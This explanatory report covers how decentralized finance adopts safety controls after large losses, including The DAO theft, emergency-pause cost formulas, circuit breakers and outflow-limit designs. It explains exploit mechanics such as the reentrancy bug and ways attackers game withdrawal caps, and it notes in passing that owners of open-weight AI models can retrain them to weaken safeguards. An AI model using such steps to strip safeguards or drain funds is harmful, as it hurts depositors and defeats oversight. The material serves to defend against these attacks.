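# Safety controls after major losses in decentralized finance, open-source software and open-weight AI

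## Permissionless communities, and how to tell whether a loss caused a change

A permissionless community is a technical community in which anyone may use, copy, build on or publish to the shared system without approval. The main examples are the communities around decentralized finance (DeFi), open-source software and AI models with downloadable weights. Each has had to decide how many safety controls to accept, such as a way to stop a program that is losing money or a rule about who may publish code. People often say that such communities accept these controls only after a large loss. The 2016 theft from an investment fund called The DAO illustrates this claim and shows why it is hard to test.

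### Who can impose a control, and who can escape it

In DeFi, programs on a blockchain provide lending, trading and similar services in place of a bank or broker. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers keep in common, each checking new entries against the same rules. A smart contract is a program on the ledger that holds and moves assets by its own rules. A protocol is a set of smart contracts that together offer one service, along with the team or token holders who govern it. Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DeFi, note that any user of a permissionless blockchain can launch a financial service there. They also describe "operators" who may have the power to upgrade a protocol, freeze it or shut it down. So a protocol's team can impose a control on its own users, provided the contracts give it that power. Users who dislike the control can usually withdraw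 their money, and a rival can copy the code and launch it without the control, although the copy starts with no money in it.

Open-source software is code whose licence lets anyone read, change and redistribute it. Programmers download much of it from package registries, which are public services such as npm (for JavaScript) and PyPI (for Python). A registry's operator can refuse an upload, remove a package or require a stronger login from publishers. A publisher who objects can post the code elsewhere, and anyone can copy a project and continue it under a new name. Leaving has a disadvantage here too, because programmers' tools search the main registry by default.

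An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. Its developer has full control until release and can decide not to release it. A site that hosts the files can later take them down or require users to accept terms before downloading. Neither the developer nor the site can remove a copy from someone else's machine, and the owner of that machine can retrain the model to weaken its safeguards. Controls are easiest to escape in this community because a copy works just as well if nobody else uses it.

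### The DAO

The DAO, short for "decentralized autonomous organization", was a fund with no managers. Investors sent ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, to a smart contract that the German company Slock.it had largely written. In return they received tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. By late May 2016 the contract held 11.5 million ether, worth about $150 million and 16% of all ether, according to Hacking, Distributed's *A Call for a Temporary Moratorium on The DAO* (2016).

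The DAO's appeal was that nobody could interfere with it. Its promoters advertised "immutable, unstoppable, and irrefutable computer code", a phrase the Atlanta Fed later quoted in an account of the affair. Supporters of smart contracts called this idea "code is law", meaning that whatever the program permits is allowed and no court or manager may overrule it afterwards. The drawback is that a blockchain makes a completed transaction final even if it came from an exploit, as Fortune (2016) explained after the theft. No authority stood above The DAO that could simply return the money.

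The early warnings about The DAO did not all concern the programming error that the thief would use. On 27 May the researchers Dino Mark, Vlad Zamfir and Emin Gün Sirer asked The DAO's curators, who decided which proposals could receive money, to stop approving any until the developers had made repairs. Their seven concerns were about incentives and did not include that error. For instance, an investor who voted could not leave until the vote closed, so opponents of a bad proposal had reason not to vote against it, and a large holder could then push it through with a late block of yes votes.

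A day earlier Slock.it had published a security plan. It had first intended to offer a bug bounty, which pays anyone who reports a flaw, and to commission several outside audits of the code. According to Slock.it's *DAO.Security* (2016), the company dropped both because the community saw no need for anything so complex and costly. Slock.it instead requested 8,000 ether, about $96,000 at the price in the document and less than 1/1,400 of the fund, to employ one expert for a year.

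Then, on 9 June, Peter Vessenes published a blog post warning about the kind of bug that the thief would exploit. Gerard lists the post among his sources in *The DAO*. Slock.it's chief operating officer, Stephan Tual, replied on 12 June, five days before the theft began. His headline, reproduced in R Street Institute's *Lessons from the downfall of a $150M crowdfunded experiment in decentralized governance*, said that no DAO funds were at risk.

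An investor who wanted to leave could not withdraw ether directly. She had to call a function named splitDAO, which moved her share into a new "child DAO". The function paid out before recording that her share was gone, and on Ethereum a payment can trigger the recipient's code. The attacker's code used that moment to call splitDAO again. Because the balance had not yet been updated, the function paid again, and the cycle repeated many times within one transaction. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, described the pattern the same day in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* (2016). Hacking, Distributed's *Thoughts on The DAO Hack* (2016) points out that an earlier audit of Ethereum's underlying machinery had identified the flaw as a danger to applications.

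The attacker took more than $50 million in ether but could not spend it yet, because a child DAO locked its contents for about 27 days. Mark, Zamfir and Sirer had criticized this obstacle to withdrawal and recommended instant withdrawals. If the developers had added instant withdrawals without fixing the bug, the attacker might have been able to withdraw the ether the same day.

### The fork, and the people who refused it

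Ethereum's developers first proposed a soft fork, a tightening of the network's rules. Miners, who then added new blocks to the ledger, would reject any transaction that took ether out of The DAO or its children. Meanwhile, friendly hackers used the thief's own method to move the remaining ether to safety. Two days before the soft fork was due, researchers argued on Hacking, Distributed (2016) that the new rule would let attackers clog the network, and the developers abandoned the plan.

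The remaining option was a hard fork, a rule change that older software rejects, so the network splits in two if some operators decline to upgrade. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit behind much of the software, that no single entity, including the foundation, could make the decision. Holders of ether voted instead, with one vote per coin, on whether the most popular Ethereum program would adopt the fork by default. More than 85% of the votes were in favour, according to *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022).

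On 20 July the new software moved about 12 million ether from the thief's and the rescuers' contracts into a recovery contract, where investors could exchange 100 tokens for one ether. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that roughly 85% of miners adopted the software. The fork reassigned certain balances as a one-time exception and kept every earlier transaction on record, so Fortune's description of it as a rollback of the ledger was not strictly accurate.

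It is debatable whether "the community" decided. *The Societal Implications of Blockchain Technology in the Evolution of Humanity* (2025) describes how a fairly small group of influential people intervened quickly and everyone else then ratified the intervention by adopting it. That seems about right, and it fits Wilcke's statement better than it first appears to, because the developers could not compel anyone, but they wrote the options and chose how to set the default.

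A minority continued the old chain, on which the thief kept the ether, and named it Ethereum Classic. In their declaration of independence, they made "code is law" a founding principle and objected that the coin vote was unrepresentative. The foundation put its resources behind the forked chain, but Buterin (2016), in *Onward from the Hard Fork*, accepted that anyone could use the Ethereum code to run another chain. The fork was the most drastic remedy available, and it bound only the people who chose to install it.

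### Five dates

Classifying The DAO as "control adopted after a loss" leaves out which control was adopted and who adopted it. A control's history has at least five dates, and most of the information is in the gaps between them.

Five days after the theft, Bill Marino, a lawyer and computer scientist, wrote on Hacking, Distributed (2016) that he had been urging "escape hatches" for smart contracts since the previous October. The simplest is an off switch, a true-or-false value that the splitDAO function checks before it runs and that the curators or a quorum of investors can flip. Marino thought it would have been easy to build and would have stopped the theft soon after someone noticed it. But it had to be in the contract from the start, and The DAO had nothing like it.

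| Date | What it marks | An off switch for The DAO |
|---|---|---|
| Control available | Someone could build it with existing tools | By October 2015 |
| Warning given | Someone describes the danger in public | 9 June 2016 for this type of bug |
| Loss | The incident happens | 17 June 2016 |
| Control adopted | A project or community puts it to use | Never |
| Control enforced | People can no longer skip it | Never |

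A long gap between the first date and the fourth means that technology was not the obstacle. The second date needs care, because a warning is relevant only to the danger it describes. Dating the warning to the 27 May call for a moratorium would imply that The DAO's developers were negligent for three weeks. The warning about the bug itself gave them eight days to fix a contract that could not easily be updated. The last two dates differ whenever a control is optional, because it then protects only those who adopt it.

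The fork does not fill the empty cells. It repaired one loss and left no switch behind for the next.

### Why "after a loss" proves little

Elem and Talmon (2026), in *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, list 705 exploit incidents in and around DeFi between 2016 and 2026, or about one every five days. Suppose a protocol picks the launch date of a new control at random. If incidents also arrive at random, with an average gap of *g* days, the chance that at least one falls in the *w* days before the launch is 1 − e^(−*w*/*g*). With a gap of 5.2 days and a window of 30, that chance is 99.7%. Practically every control in DeFi therefore launched within a month after an exploit, including controls that would have launched without one.

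Even if only major losses are counted, a change can easily follow one by chance. Elem and Talmon set aside 10 systemic collapses, such as that of the Terra/Luna currency, and 94 frauds and other cases in which no emergency power could have helped. Of the 601 remaining cases, fewer than 50 account for about 80% of the money lost. Rounding up to 50 gives an average of one every 73 days. At that rate, a random date has a 71% chance of falling within three months after a very large exploit and a 92% chance of falling within six.

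These percentages are rough, because incidents come in clusters and the rate has changed. Zhou and colleagues counted 181 incidents on two blockchains in the four years to April 2022, about one every eight days. *Security Alliance’s latest funding bids lag by 88% despite on-chain crime wave* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the Security Alliance, which runs an emergency hotline for Ethereum projects, worked on 85 cases in a single week of November 2026. A rate for DeFi also doesn't apply to package registries or AI models. Where major losses are rare, a control that soon follows one is better evidence that the loss caused it.

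Selection bias is also a problem, because someone who starts from adopted controls and looks backwards for a loss will always find one and will miss the losses that led to nothing. The DAO's aftermath provides an example of this too. About 75,000 of the rescued ether had no claimant, and in January 2026 the people in charge of it announced that they would spend it on Ethereum's security, DL News reported. The Security Alliance sought $370,000 for three projects in one of the resulting funding rounds, which required applicants to attract donations of their own first. After two months, during a wave of thefts worth billions of dollars, it had received $206. A public complaint brought the total to about $47,000. The group has other donors, but the losses alone had clearly prompted few donations to these projects.

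### What would count as better evidence

The reasons people give at the time are some evidence that a loss caused a change. The link is clear for the hard fork, because its specification lists The DAO's accounts and would not have existed without the theft. Few controls are so clearly tied to a loss. People also use disasters to push for changes they already wanted, as Marino did when the theft gave him an audience for an idea he had held for eight months. A stated reason is stronger evidence if the same people are on record as having rejected the control before the loss.

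Adoption figures can help show whether a loss caused a change when there is a comparison group. If a theft exposes a weakness in lending protocols and leads them to adopt a safeguard, adoption should jump among those protocols and rise much less, over the same months, among projects that don't share the weakness. Without that second group, a safeguard that was already spreading steadily will look like a response to the most recent loss. The DAO theft offers no such comparison, because everyone on Ethereum learned of it at once and the only group that refused the remedy objected to it in principle.

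The most persuasive evidence that a loss caused a change is probably a warning that people ignored until the loss. If a community declines a control offered at a known price, then accepts it after a loss at much the same price, the loss is the obvious difference. Slock.it's security plan provides the first half of such a case, with a date and a reason for the refusal. But Slock.it was the seller, so investors may have been rejecting its fee more than the idea of an audit, and The DAO did not last long enough for them to reconsider. Another review might not have caught the bug anyway, since the designer of Solidity, the language in which Slock.it wrote the contract, had already looked over the code.

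## Why a safeguard can look too costly until someone loses money

A project pays for an emergency control every year but benefits only in a year when someone attacks. Rejecting the control can therefore be sensible, depending on how likely an attack is and whose money is at risk. Slock.it dropped outside audits of The DAO partly because of their cost. Elem and Talmon express this trade-off as a formula, which helps to explain why a theft from one project can change the decision at another.

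### When an emergency pause pays for itself

An emergency pause stops some or all of a protocol's operations when a person or a monitoring program triggers it. Elem and Talmon give the expected cost of having such a control as

expected cost = *C* + Σ Pr(*h*) × (*T* × *D*(*h*) + *B*)

where the sum Σ runs over every type of attack *h* that the designers consider possible. The terms are:

- *C* is the standing cost, meaning what the control costs while nothing goes wrong. It includes any loss of users' trust that nobody can interfere with their money.
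- Pr(*h*) is the probability of an attack of type *h* in the period, here one year.
- *T* is the time it takes to contain the attack.
- *D*(*h*) is the money lost per unit of time until then.
- *B* is the disruption that the control causes to everyone else, such as traders who cannot close a position during a pause.

Elem and Talmon count *B* once per use, however long the pause lasts. This is a simplification, since a borrower who cannot add collateral for three days is worse off than one who has to wait an hour. They also let designers include "no incident" as one of the types. Read literally, the formula would then count disruption even in years without an incident, so it is better to leave that type out.

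The probability at which a control becomes worth having follows in a few steps. Take a single type of attack with a yearly probability *p*. Without a pause, the attack runs for a time *T*₀, until the thief has taken everything within reach, and the expected cost is *p* × *T*₀ × *D*. With a pause it runs for a shorter time *T*₁, and the expected cost is *C* + *p* × (*T*₁ × *D* + *B*). Write *S* for the loss that the pause prevents, which is (*T*₀ − *T*₁) × *D*. As long as *S* is larger than *B*, the pause is the cheaper option when

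*p* > *C* / (*S* − *B*)

If *B* is larger than *S*, the pause never pays, because using it does more damage than it prevents.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a pause would save $60 million in an attack but disrupt $2 million of business, and that keeping it available costs $1.5 million a year. The threshold is 1.5 / (60 − 2), or about 2.6% a year, so the pause is worth having if attacks are likely to happen more often than about once every 39 years.

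This calculation includes everyone's losses, but the team that decides may consider only its own. Suppose the team bears a fifth of what users lose, through lower fees and a damaged reputation, but all of the standing cost and the disruption. The pause then saves the team $12 million in an attack, and the threshold rises to 1.5 / (12 − 2), or 15%. If the probability of an attack is between 2.6% and 15%, the pause would benefit the team and its users taken together, but the team would still expect to lose money on it. Elem and Talmon leave such differences between stakeholders to future research.

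Two practical problems also raise the threshold. Someone may trigger the pause by mistake, which costs *B* without preventing a loss, and the pause may come too late to help.

| Assumption | Yearly attack probability above which the pause pays |
|---|---|
| The team counts all losses | 2.6% |
| The team counts all losses, but a false alarm triggers the pause every second year | 4.3% |
| The team counts all losses, but the pause works in only half of attacks | 5.4% |
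| The team counts a fifth of users' losses | 15% |

Such percentages are only rough for a real protocol, because *C* and *B* are what Elem and Talmon call "structured thinking tools" that a designer cannot estimate with much confidence. The formula is more useful for working out which way a decision will move when something changes.

### What changes after a theft elsewhere

A theft from one protocol is evidence about the risk to others, especially those that share its code or design. It may also change how users feel about a pause. Elem and Talmon estimate the standing cost of emergency powers as the market value of a protocol's tokens, multiplied by the discount investors apply because somebody holds those powers, and by (1 − *s*). Here *s* is the community's average sentiment towards emergency controls, on a scale from −1 to 1.

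Suppose the tokens in the example are worth $100 million, the discount is 1.5% a year and sentiment is neutral. This gives the standing cost of $1.5 million used above. The team initially puts the yearly probability of an attack at 10%, below its threshold of 15%, and decides against a pause. Then a similar protocol's users lose their money in a theft. The team raises its estimate to 13%, and sentiment rises to 0.2, which cuts the standing cost to $1.2 million and the threshold to 12%. The estimate now exceeds the threshold, so the pause is worth its cost. Neither change would have been enough alone, so two modest shifts in opinion can look to outsiders like a sudden change of mind.

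The evidence that sentiment works this way is thin. Elem and Talmon used a program that scores the emotional tone of words to rate 271 forum and Twitter posts, which they sorted into ten groups. The group averages range from −0.267, for general talk about DeFi hacks, to +0.236, for talk about recovering stolen money, with a nearly neutral mean of +0.028. They conclude that this validates their formula for the standing cost, which seems too strong because they did not measure that cost separately or compare one community before and after a loss. Such a program may also give a low score to a post about a theft, whatever its writer thinks of pauses.

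Floods provide better evidence that a loss elsewhere changes what people believe about their own risk. Gallagher (2013), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, compared large regional floods in the United States with the number of flood insurance policies in each community. Purchases jumped in the year after a flood, then declined steadily to their old level. Unflooded communities in the same television market also bought more insurance, at a third of the rate. Gallagher found that this pattern best fits people who update their beliefs sensibly but forget past floods or never knew of them.

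Households have to renew insurance, but a pause function stays in a contract until someone removes it. A brief scare could therefore lead DeFi projects to add a lasting control, while it would lead homeowners to buy only temporary cover.

### Rare, large losses are hard to learn from

Elem and Talmon counted $9.6 billion in losses from exploits. Fewer than 50 exploits caused about 80% of those losses, at an average of more than $150 million each, while the other 550 or so averaged about $3.5 million. A control that works against the largest thefts is worth having even if it does nothing about the rest, but most teams will never experience one of those thefts firsthand.

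Suppose a protocol has a 5% yearly chance of a major attack, almost twice the 2.6% at which the pause in the example becomes worthwhile for everyone. It still has a 60% chance of going ten years without one. To be 95% confident from its own history that the risk was below 2.6%, the team would need about 115 years without an attack. Teams have to learn from each other's losses, so reacting to a theft from another protocol can be more rational than it looks.

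Even the combined record is hard to interpret. *Pricing the DeFi Tail* (Bundi, 2026) merged seven public lists into 1,075 incidents since 2020 and found an average loss of $8.79 million but a median of only $0.50 million. A few disasters determine the average, so *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (2026) treats it as an unreliable summary for any category that includes one. Bundi also fitted a curve to the largest losses from lending protocols. Leaving out the single worst theft cut the measure of how heavy the curve's tail was from 0.75 to 0.35, and one more theft could presumably raise it by as much.

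Elem and Talmon report that losses follow a power law, meaning that doubling the size of a loss always cuts its frequency by the same factor. Their evidence is a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with a statistic of 0.150 and a p-value below 0.001. The statistic is the largest gap between the cumulative curves for the actual losses and the fitted power law, so at some loss size the fitted curve is off by 15 percentage points on the share of incidents that were smaller.

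The p-value is evidence against the power law. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, recommend drawing thousands of artificial data sets from the fitted curve and fitting a new power law to each. The p-value is the fraction of these data sets that fit worse than the real data. A value below 0.001 means that true power-law data would almost never fit so badly, and Clauset and his co-authors rule out a power law at 0.1 or below. They explain in a footnote that researchers usually welcome a small p-value because they are testing a hypothesis they hope to reject, whereas in a goodness-of-fit test they hope to keep the hypothesis.

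The finding that a few thefts cause most of the damage is a simple count, so the mistake affects only guesses about how far the next theft could exceed the record. Bundi fitted two curves to the losses for each of seven types of protocol. The far end of the first behaves like a power law, while the second is lognormal, so extreme losses eventually become rarer than on the first. Neither curve fit clearly better for any type. This is unsurprising because each type had only 20 to 51 large losses, and simulations by Clauset and colleagues show that even 100 observations are too few to tell such curves apart reliably.

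### Other reasons for waiting

The formula assumes that somebody adds up costs and benefits. Several older theories give other explanations for the same delay, and they differ on what a loss should change.

The simplest explanation is that the people who decide whether to add a safeguard don't lose the money. Bundi notes that DeFi has no deposit insurance, so depositors bear any loss that a protocol's reserves don't cover. Of the ten largest lending protocols in June 2026, four disclosed such a reserve. All four reserves could cover an average year's losses, but they held about 5% of what Bundi estimates they would need in the worst year out of a thousand. To some extent, depositors demand higher interest for this risk. The six protocols without a reserve paid on average 0.54 percentage points more than US Treasury bills, which roughly matches their expected losses, but three of the six paid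 less than Treasury bills. If this is the main reason for delay, teams with their own money at stake should adopt controls early, and a theft from another protocol's users should change little unless depositors start to leave.

Shared defences also have a free-rider problem, which the economist Mancur Olson described in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Each member of a large group benefits from a common good whether or not that member pays, so the group provides too little of it. Suppose a monitoring service costs $1.5 million a year and saves each of ten protocols $300,000. Together they would save twice what it costs, but none of them would buy it alone. Protocols are still tempted to let others pay after a loss, so on this theory they would be expected to add pauses to their own contracts after a theft while joint projects remain short of money. The Security Alliance's $206 in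 donations is consistent with this, as is Bundi's observation that recovery funds shared between protocols are not standard practice.

In one theory from political science, attention is the scarce resource. *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) traces the term "focusing event" to John Kingdon's 1984 book on how issues reach a government's agenda. Kingdon thought that problems, proposed solutions and political conditions develop separately, and that change becomes possible when they come together. A crisis can bring them together. In 1997, Thomas Birkland tightened the definition of a potential focusing event to a sudden, relatively rare event that harms an identifiable place or community and that the public and policymakers learn of at almost the same time.

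Birkland wrote "potential" because many disasters change nothing. The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill broke a long deadlock in the US Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, but school shootings seldom lead to new policy despite attracting enormous attention. DeLeo and colleagues cite research that a single event tends not to be enough to bring about change, which follows accumulated experience. They also caution that a new law after a disaster doesn't prove learning, since many such laws only send more money to existing programmes.

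The theory fits DeFi best for the largest thefts, because exploits in general happen every five days, too often to count as rare. If it is right, communities will adopt solutions that someone had already worked out, such as Marino's off switch, and will do so soon after the event or not at all. Adoption should also depend on publicity. By contrast, a team that was only revising its estimate of the risk would react more to an obscure theft from a protocol with the same code than to a famous theft unrelated to its own design.

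People also learn the wrong lesson when luck prevents a disaster. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose mission succeeded, failed or escaped failure by chance. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both much higher than the one who failed. In further experiments, people who knew of a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, although they did not necessarily think failure was less likely.

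A near miss in DeFi might be a flaw that a friendly hacker finds first, or a theft after which the thief returns the money. If communities treat these events as successes, they will adopt controls after losses and ignore near misses that are equally informative. But how people describe a near miss seems to matter. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people took more precautions when they saw a near miss as a disaster that almost happened, and fewer when they saw it as one that did not happen.

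Finally, some people object to central power on principle, however likely an attack is. The clearest example is those who stayed on the original Ethereum chain. Elem and Talmon describe a wider ambivalence among communities, which demand intervention during a crisis but regard the power to intervene as a back door the rest of the time. People often object more to who holds the power than to what it does. When the exchange Bybit listed VeChain among blockchains with hidden freezing functions, VeChain replied that its blocklist rested on a community vote, held in December 2019 after a theft, and not on an administrator's key.

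A theft should not change the minds of people who object to a control on principle, so if their community then adopts it, either they were overruled or new people joined. The objectors might also accept a limit that applies automatically or that users voted for, after rejecting the same limit when a small group would have controlled it.

### Stock exchanges and Binance

Stock exchanges, like permissionless communities, have waited for a loss before adding a safeguard. On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, fell 22.6% in a day. A presidential task force under Nicholas Brady recommended circuit breakers the following January, and by October 1988 US exchanges had rules that stopped trading for an hour if the index fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. Some futures exchanges had already used a similar safeguard, limits on daily price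 movements, for decades.

In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the same index lost about 9% and regained most of it that afternoon. The market-wide halt was not triggered because by then it required a fall of at least 10%. Within five weeks the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US regulator, approved five-minute pauses for individual large stocks whose price moved 10% in five minutes. The crash was partly a near miss, since most prices had recovered by the end of the day. The regulator still acted, perhaps because nobody who had watched the index fall could mistake the recovery for a success.

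Two famous crashes suggest that openness is not what makes people wait for a loss before adopting controls, though they cannot show how often exchanges adopt them in advance. Bundi found that large losses in DeFi's four core sectors, which include lending and trading, are no more extreme relative to smaller ones than banks' losses from fraud and failed systems. DeFi differs in enforcement, because a protocol that adds a delay has to compete with protocols that don't. The circuit breakers applied to every US stock exchange, so none could attract traders by leaving them out, and regulators require banks to hold capital against operational losses.

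The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance in late October 2026 tests another part of the explanation. Binance is a centralized exchange, a company that holds its customers' assets and can put whatever checks it likes on withdrawals. Hackers probably compromised the systems that sign Binance's transactions, so the transfers carried valid signatures, according to *Binance’s $6.4B hack* (crypto research regulation lab, 2026). Binance promised to compensate customers in full (Ishtiaque, 2026, *Binance Confirms $6.3B Security Breach, Freezes $3B in Assets*), but they still withdrew a net $4.72 billion (IBTimes UK, 2026, *Binance Sees $4.65B Withdrawal Spike After Hack*).

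Binance therefore bore a loss that a DeFi team might have left to its users, and it had no community to persuade before adding a safeguard. Losses falling on users and objections to central power may not fully explain, then, why Binance lacked controls that could stop a theft of this size, although it may have spent heavily on security and been outwitted. Speed was also part of what it sold. In Claims Journal's *A $6 Billion Hack Puts Crypto’s Wall Street Rebellion on Trial* (2026), Joshua Lim of the trading firm FalconX says that both centralized and decentralized services had catered to retail users who expected instant, irreversible transfers, but that the customers are changing as large institutions arrive. Some of those institutions want to be able to stop or reverse a payment, which would make a control less of a commercial drawback even if no one changed their mind.

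The companies Tether and Circle were able to freeze some of the stolen money because they kept central control over the dollar-backed tokens they issue. The thief accepted a loss to escape that control. Crypto Research Regulation Lab reports that in one trade the thief exchanged $325 million of Tether's tokens for about $285 million in ether, which no issuer can freeze. About $2.4 billion ended up where no issuer could freeze it.

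After the theft, people in crypto argued about how much delay to accept. Tian Zeng, who runs the hedge fund Third Eye, told Claims Journal that he did not want the stock market's one-day wait for settlement but might accept an hour. Members of the community around Aave, the largest DeFi lending protocol, asked for limits on how fast money can flow through it. Tarun Chitra of the risk-modelling firm Gauntlet thinks AI adds to the pressure for such controls by making attacks harder to contain. Chitra also warns against copying Wall Street, because traditional firms run ageing software and often have nobody on duty outside market hours.

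On 30 October, while the argument was still going on, the DeFi service Unit announced delays on deposits and withdrawals to allow more time to identify stolen assets. It gave the Binance theft as the reason. That theft was from another company and exploited no flaw in Unit's code, so this is a clear case of a loss elsewhere changing a decision. Gallagher's flood data are a reason to check whether Unit still has the delays after a quiet year.

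## Emergency pauses and circuit breakers in decentralized finance

Besides delays like Unit's, DeFi projects have several ways to stop money from leaving. Some work only after a person or a monitoring program notices a theft, while others apply a limit even if the theft goes unnoticed. The difference matters because many thefts take only minutes.

### How each control works

A manual pause is like the off switch that Marino wanted for The DAO, but it disables every function that moves money. Those functions stop working once an authorized address sends a transaction to activate the pause, so it cannot interrupt a theft that takes only one transaction, though it can prevent a second theft.

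Designers have to decide who may pause a protocol and for how long. When the decentralized exchange Balancer launched its second version, this power belonged to a multisig, an account that acts only when a set number of keyholders sign. Some people worried that the signers could not gather fast enough in an emergency. According to Balancer's *Emergency Pause*, the project therefore gave the power to an address controlled by a handful of people in different time zones. That address could only pause the protocol, and only during the first three months.

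Lido, a service that pools ether to earn rewards for helping to run Ethereum, faces the same problem because its token holders' votes can take days. Lido's *GateSeal* describes a panic button that a designated account can press once, for a limited pause, and that expires if unused. Lido's *Circuit Breaker* describes another design with an initial pause of 21 days, which allows about ten days for two consecutive votes, four for a compulsory delay and seven for analysis.

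An outflow limit works even if no one has noticed a theft. The contract adds up withdrawals over a recent window, such as the past hour, and holds back anything above a cap. *Circuit Breakers Can Break What They Protect* (Klas, 2026) describes mistakes to avoid, based on experience building such a system. If the cap applies only to net outflow, meaning withdrawals minus deposits, an attacker can deposit money first to make room for a larger theft. The contract should therefore cap gross outflow as well. If the cap is a percentage of current deposits, an attacker who can inflate deposits can also raise the cap. Klas recommends a fixed amount that the team reviews periodically.

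The contract must also handle withdrawals that exceed the cap. If it rejects them, honest users remain exposed to falling prices, and a thief can try again in the next window. Klas prefers a withdrawal queue. The user's position closes immediately and in full, including any debt, but the funds above the cap go into escrow and the user receives a ticket for them. The contract pays out tickets as room opens under the cap. If the team discovers a theft in the meantime, it can freeze the escrow and cancel the thief's tickets. The drawback is that other programs that use the protocol must be modified to handle tickets, because they rely on receiving funds within the same transaction.

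Monitoring programs run on ordinary computers outside the blockchain. On the Sui blockchain, Klas's program rebuilds the entire state of the Kai protocol about four times a second and checks it against a list of conditions. Some conditions are exact, such as the rule that a vault's issued shares must match its assets, and any mismatch proves that something is wrong. Others require thresholds, because a jump in unpaid debt within minutes suggests a theft, while the same increase over several days suggests a falling market. When a check fails, the program sends a pause transaction, using a key that can do nothing else. Honest use never produces the states the program checks for, so Klas's team tests it by planting back doors in throwaway copies of the contracts and attacking them.

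Pre-execution checks block a bad transaction before it enters the ledger, so they can stop a theft that takes only one transaction. Elem and Talmon describe the Phylax Credible Layer, for which a protocol's developers write "assertions", or rules about states that must never occur. It works on networks with a sequencer, a computer that puts transactions in order. The sequencer first simulates each transaction and drops any that would violate an assertion. Linea, a network built on top of Ethereum, added the Credible Layer to its sequencer in January 2026. A badly written assertion would still block honest users, so Elem and Talmon's claim that the method produces no false positives by construction is true only of the rule as written. The check also cannot catch a theft that breaks none of the assertions.

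### An attack on a protected vault

Klas follows one attack through a system that combines an outflow limit, a queue and a monitoring program. A bug lets an attacker create shares in a vault without paying for them and redeem them for other people's deposits. Suppose the vault holds $100 million and the outflow limit is $2 million an hour (both figures are invented).

1. The attacker starts redeeming the fake shares. Each transaction passes the contract's own checks, and the first $2 million leaves for good.
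2. The total reaches the cap. The contract still accepts redemptions, but the cash now goes into escrow.
3. Within a few of Sui's quarter-second updates, the monitoring program finds that the vault has issued more shares than its assets can cover. It pauses the vault and the escrow.
4. The team investigates, cancels the attacker's tickets, fixes the bug and lifts the pause.

The vault loses 2% of its deposits, an amount the team chose when it set the cap. Without the monitoring program, the loss would depend on how soon a person noticed. If the team slept for eight hours, the escrow would pay out another $2 million each hour, for a total of $18 million. Without the cap, a fast thief might empty the vault before the pause took effect. A patient thief who stayed under the cap and violated none of the conditions that the program tests would get past both controls.

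Klas also advises teams to cap the protocol's losses rather than users' withdrawals of their own money, because a limit on withdrawals will trigger on every busy day. That is difficult in this example because the attacker's redemptions look like ordinary withdrawals until the program compares shares with assets. Some honest users will therefore have to wait in the same queue.

### When a limit causes losses

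A lending protocol is safe only if some money can leave quickly. Borrowers deposit collateral worth more than their loans. If its value falls too far, anyone may liquidate the loan by repaying it and taking collateral at a discount. Suppose ether worth $100 secures a loan of $80, and the price falls by 15% to $85. A liquidator can still repay the loan at a profit. If an outflow limit blocks the liquidator and the price falls by another 15%, the ether is worth only about $72 and the lenders are about $8 short.

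Klas warns that a limit tight enough to stop a thief may create bad debt in a crash, when many liquidations happen at once. One solution is to exempt liquidations, provided the contract itself calculates how much each liquidator may take. However, a thief who found a bug in that calculation would face no limit.

MakerDAO, the protocol behind the dollar-pegged token Dai, suffered failed liquidations without any circuit breaker. On 12 March 2020 ether lost more than 40% of its value in a day, and Ethereum became so congested that many liquidators could not bid in MakerDAO's auctions. The few who could bought about $8 million of collateral for almost nothing, leaving several million dollars of debt unbacked. MakerDAO's token holders soon extended the time for competing bids from ten minutes to six hours. Longer auctions helped because they gave more bidders a chance to compete, but a limit that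 kept bidders from collecting their collateral would have made the problem worse.

False alarms are a more frequent problem, especially for small protocols. Klas notes that even a generous percentage cap can be lower than a single busy day's legitimate withdrawals. Someone could also trigger the limit deliberately by repeatedly depositing and withdrawing their own money until they used up the gross cap. Either kind of false alarm prevents honest users from withdrawing unless the protocol queues withdrawals, in which case they are only paid later.

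Circuit breakers that respond to prices have drawbacks. In *Mitigating Flash Crashes in DeFi*, Vander Vos proposes, without offering test results, that a token's contract should block all transfers for five minutes after a sharp price fall. The rule would apply on every DeFi exchange, which matters because nobody can halt them all at once. Checking the price at every transfer would be the fastest method, but users would pay for each check. An outside price service would be cheaper, but an attacker might compromise it, and periodic checks could miss a crash between them. The halt would also prevent borrowers from adding the token as collateral and liquidators from selling it.

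### How quickly people have paused

In DeFi's early years, teams that could pause rarely did so quickly. Zhou and colleagues found that 87 of 183 protocols hit by incidents up to April 2022 had an emergency pause. Of those 87, 51 used it within 48 hours, including 25 within six hours and only one within the first hour.

Zhou and colleagues also found that losses were smaller when teams reacted better, on a measure that combined how quickly they paused the protocol with whether they disclosed the incident. They found no strong evidence that having an audit or a pause function reduced losses (p = 0.21). This is only weak evidence against pauses, partly because the data cover only protocols that had an incident and so would leave out any protocol where a pause prevented all losses.

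Many teams could have had some warning. In 103 of the attacks (56%), the attacker placed a contract on the blockchain in one transaction and used it in a later one. The gap averaged about an hour when the attack exploited a protocol's design rather than a coding mistake. A program could in principle have analysed the contract in that time, but in 2022 Zhou and colleagues knew of none that did.

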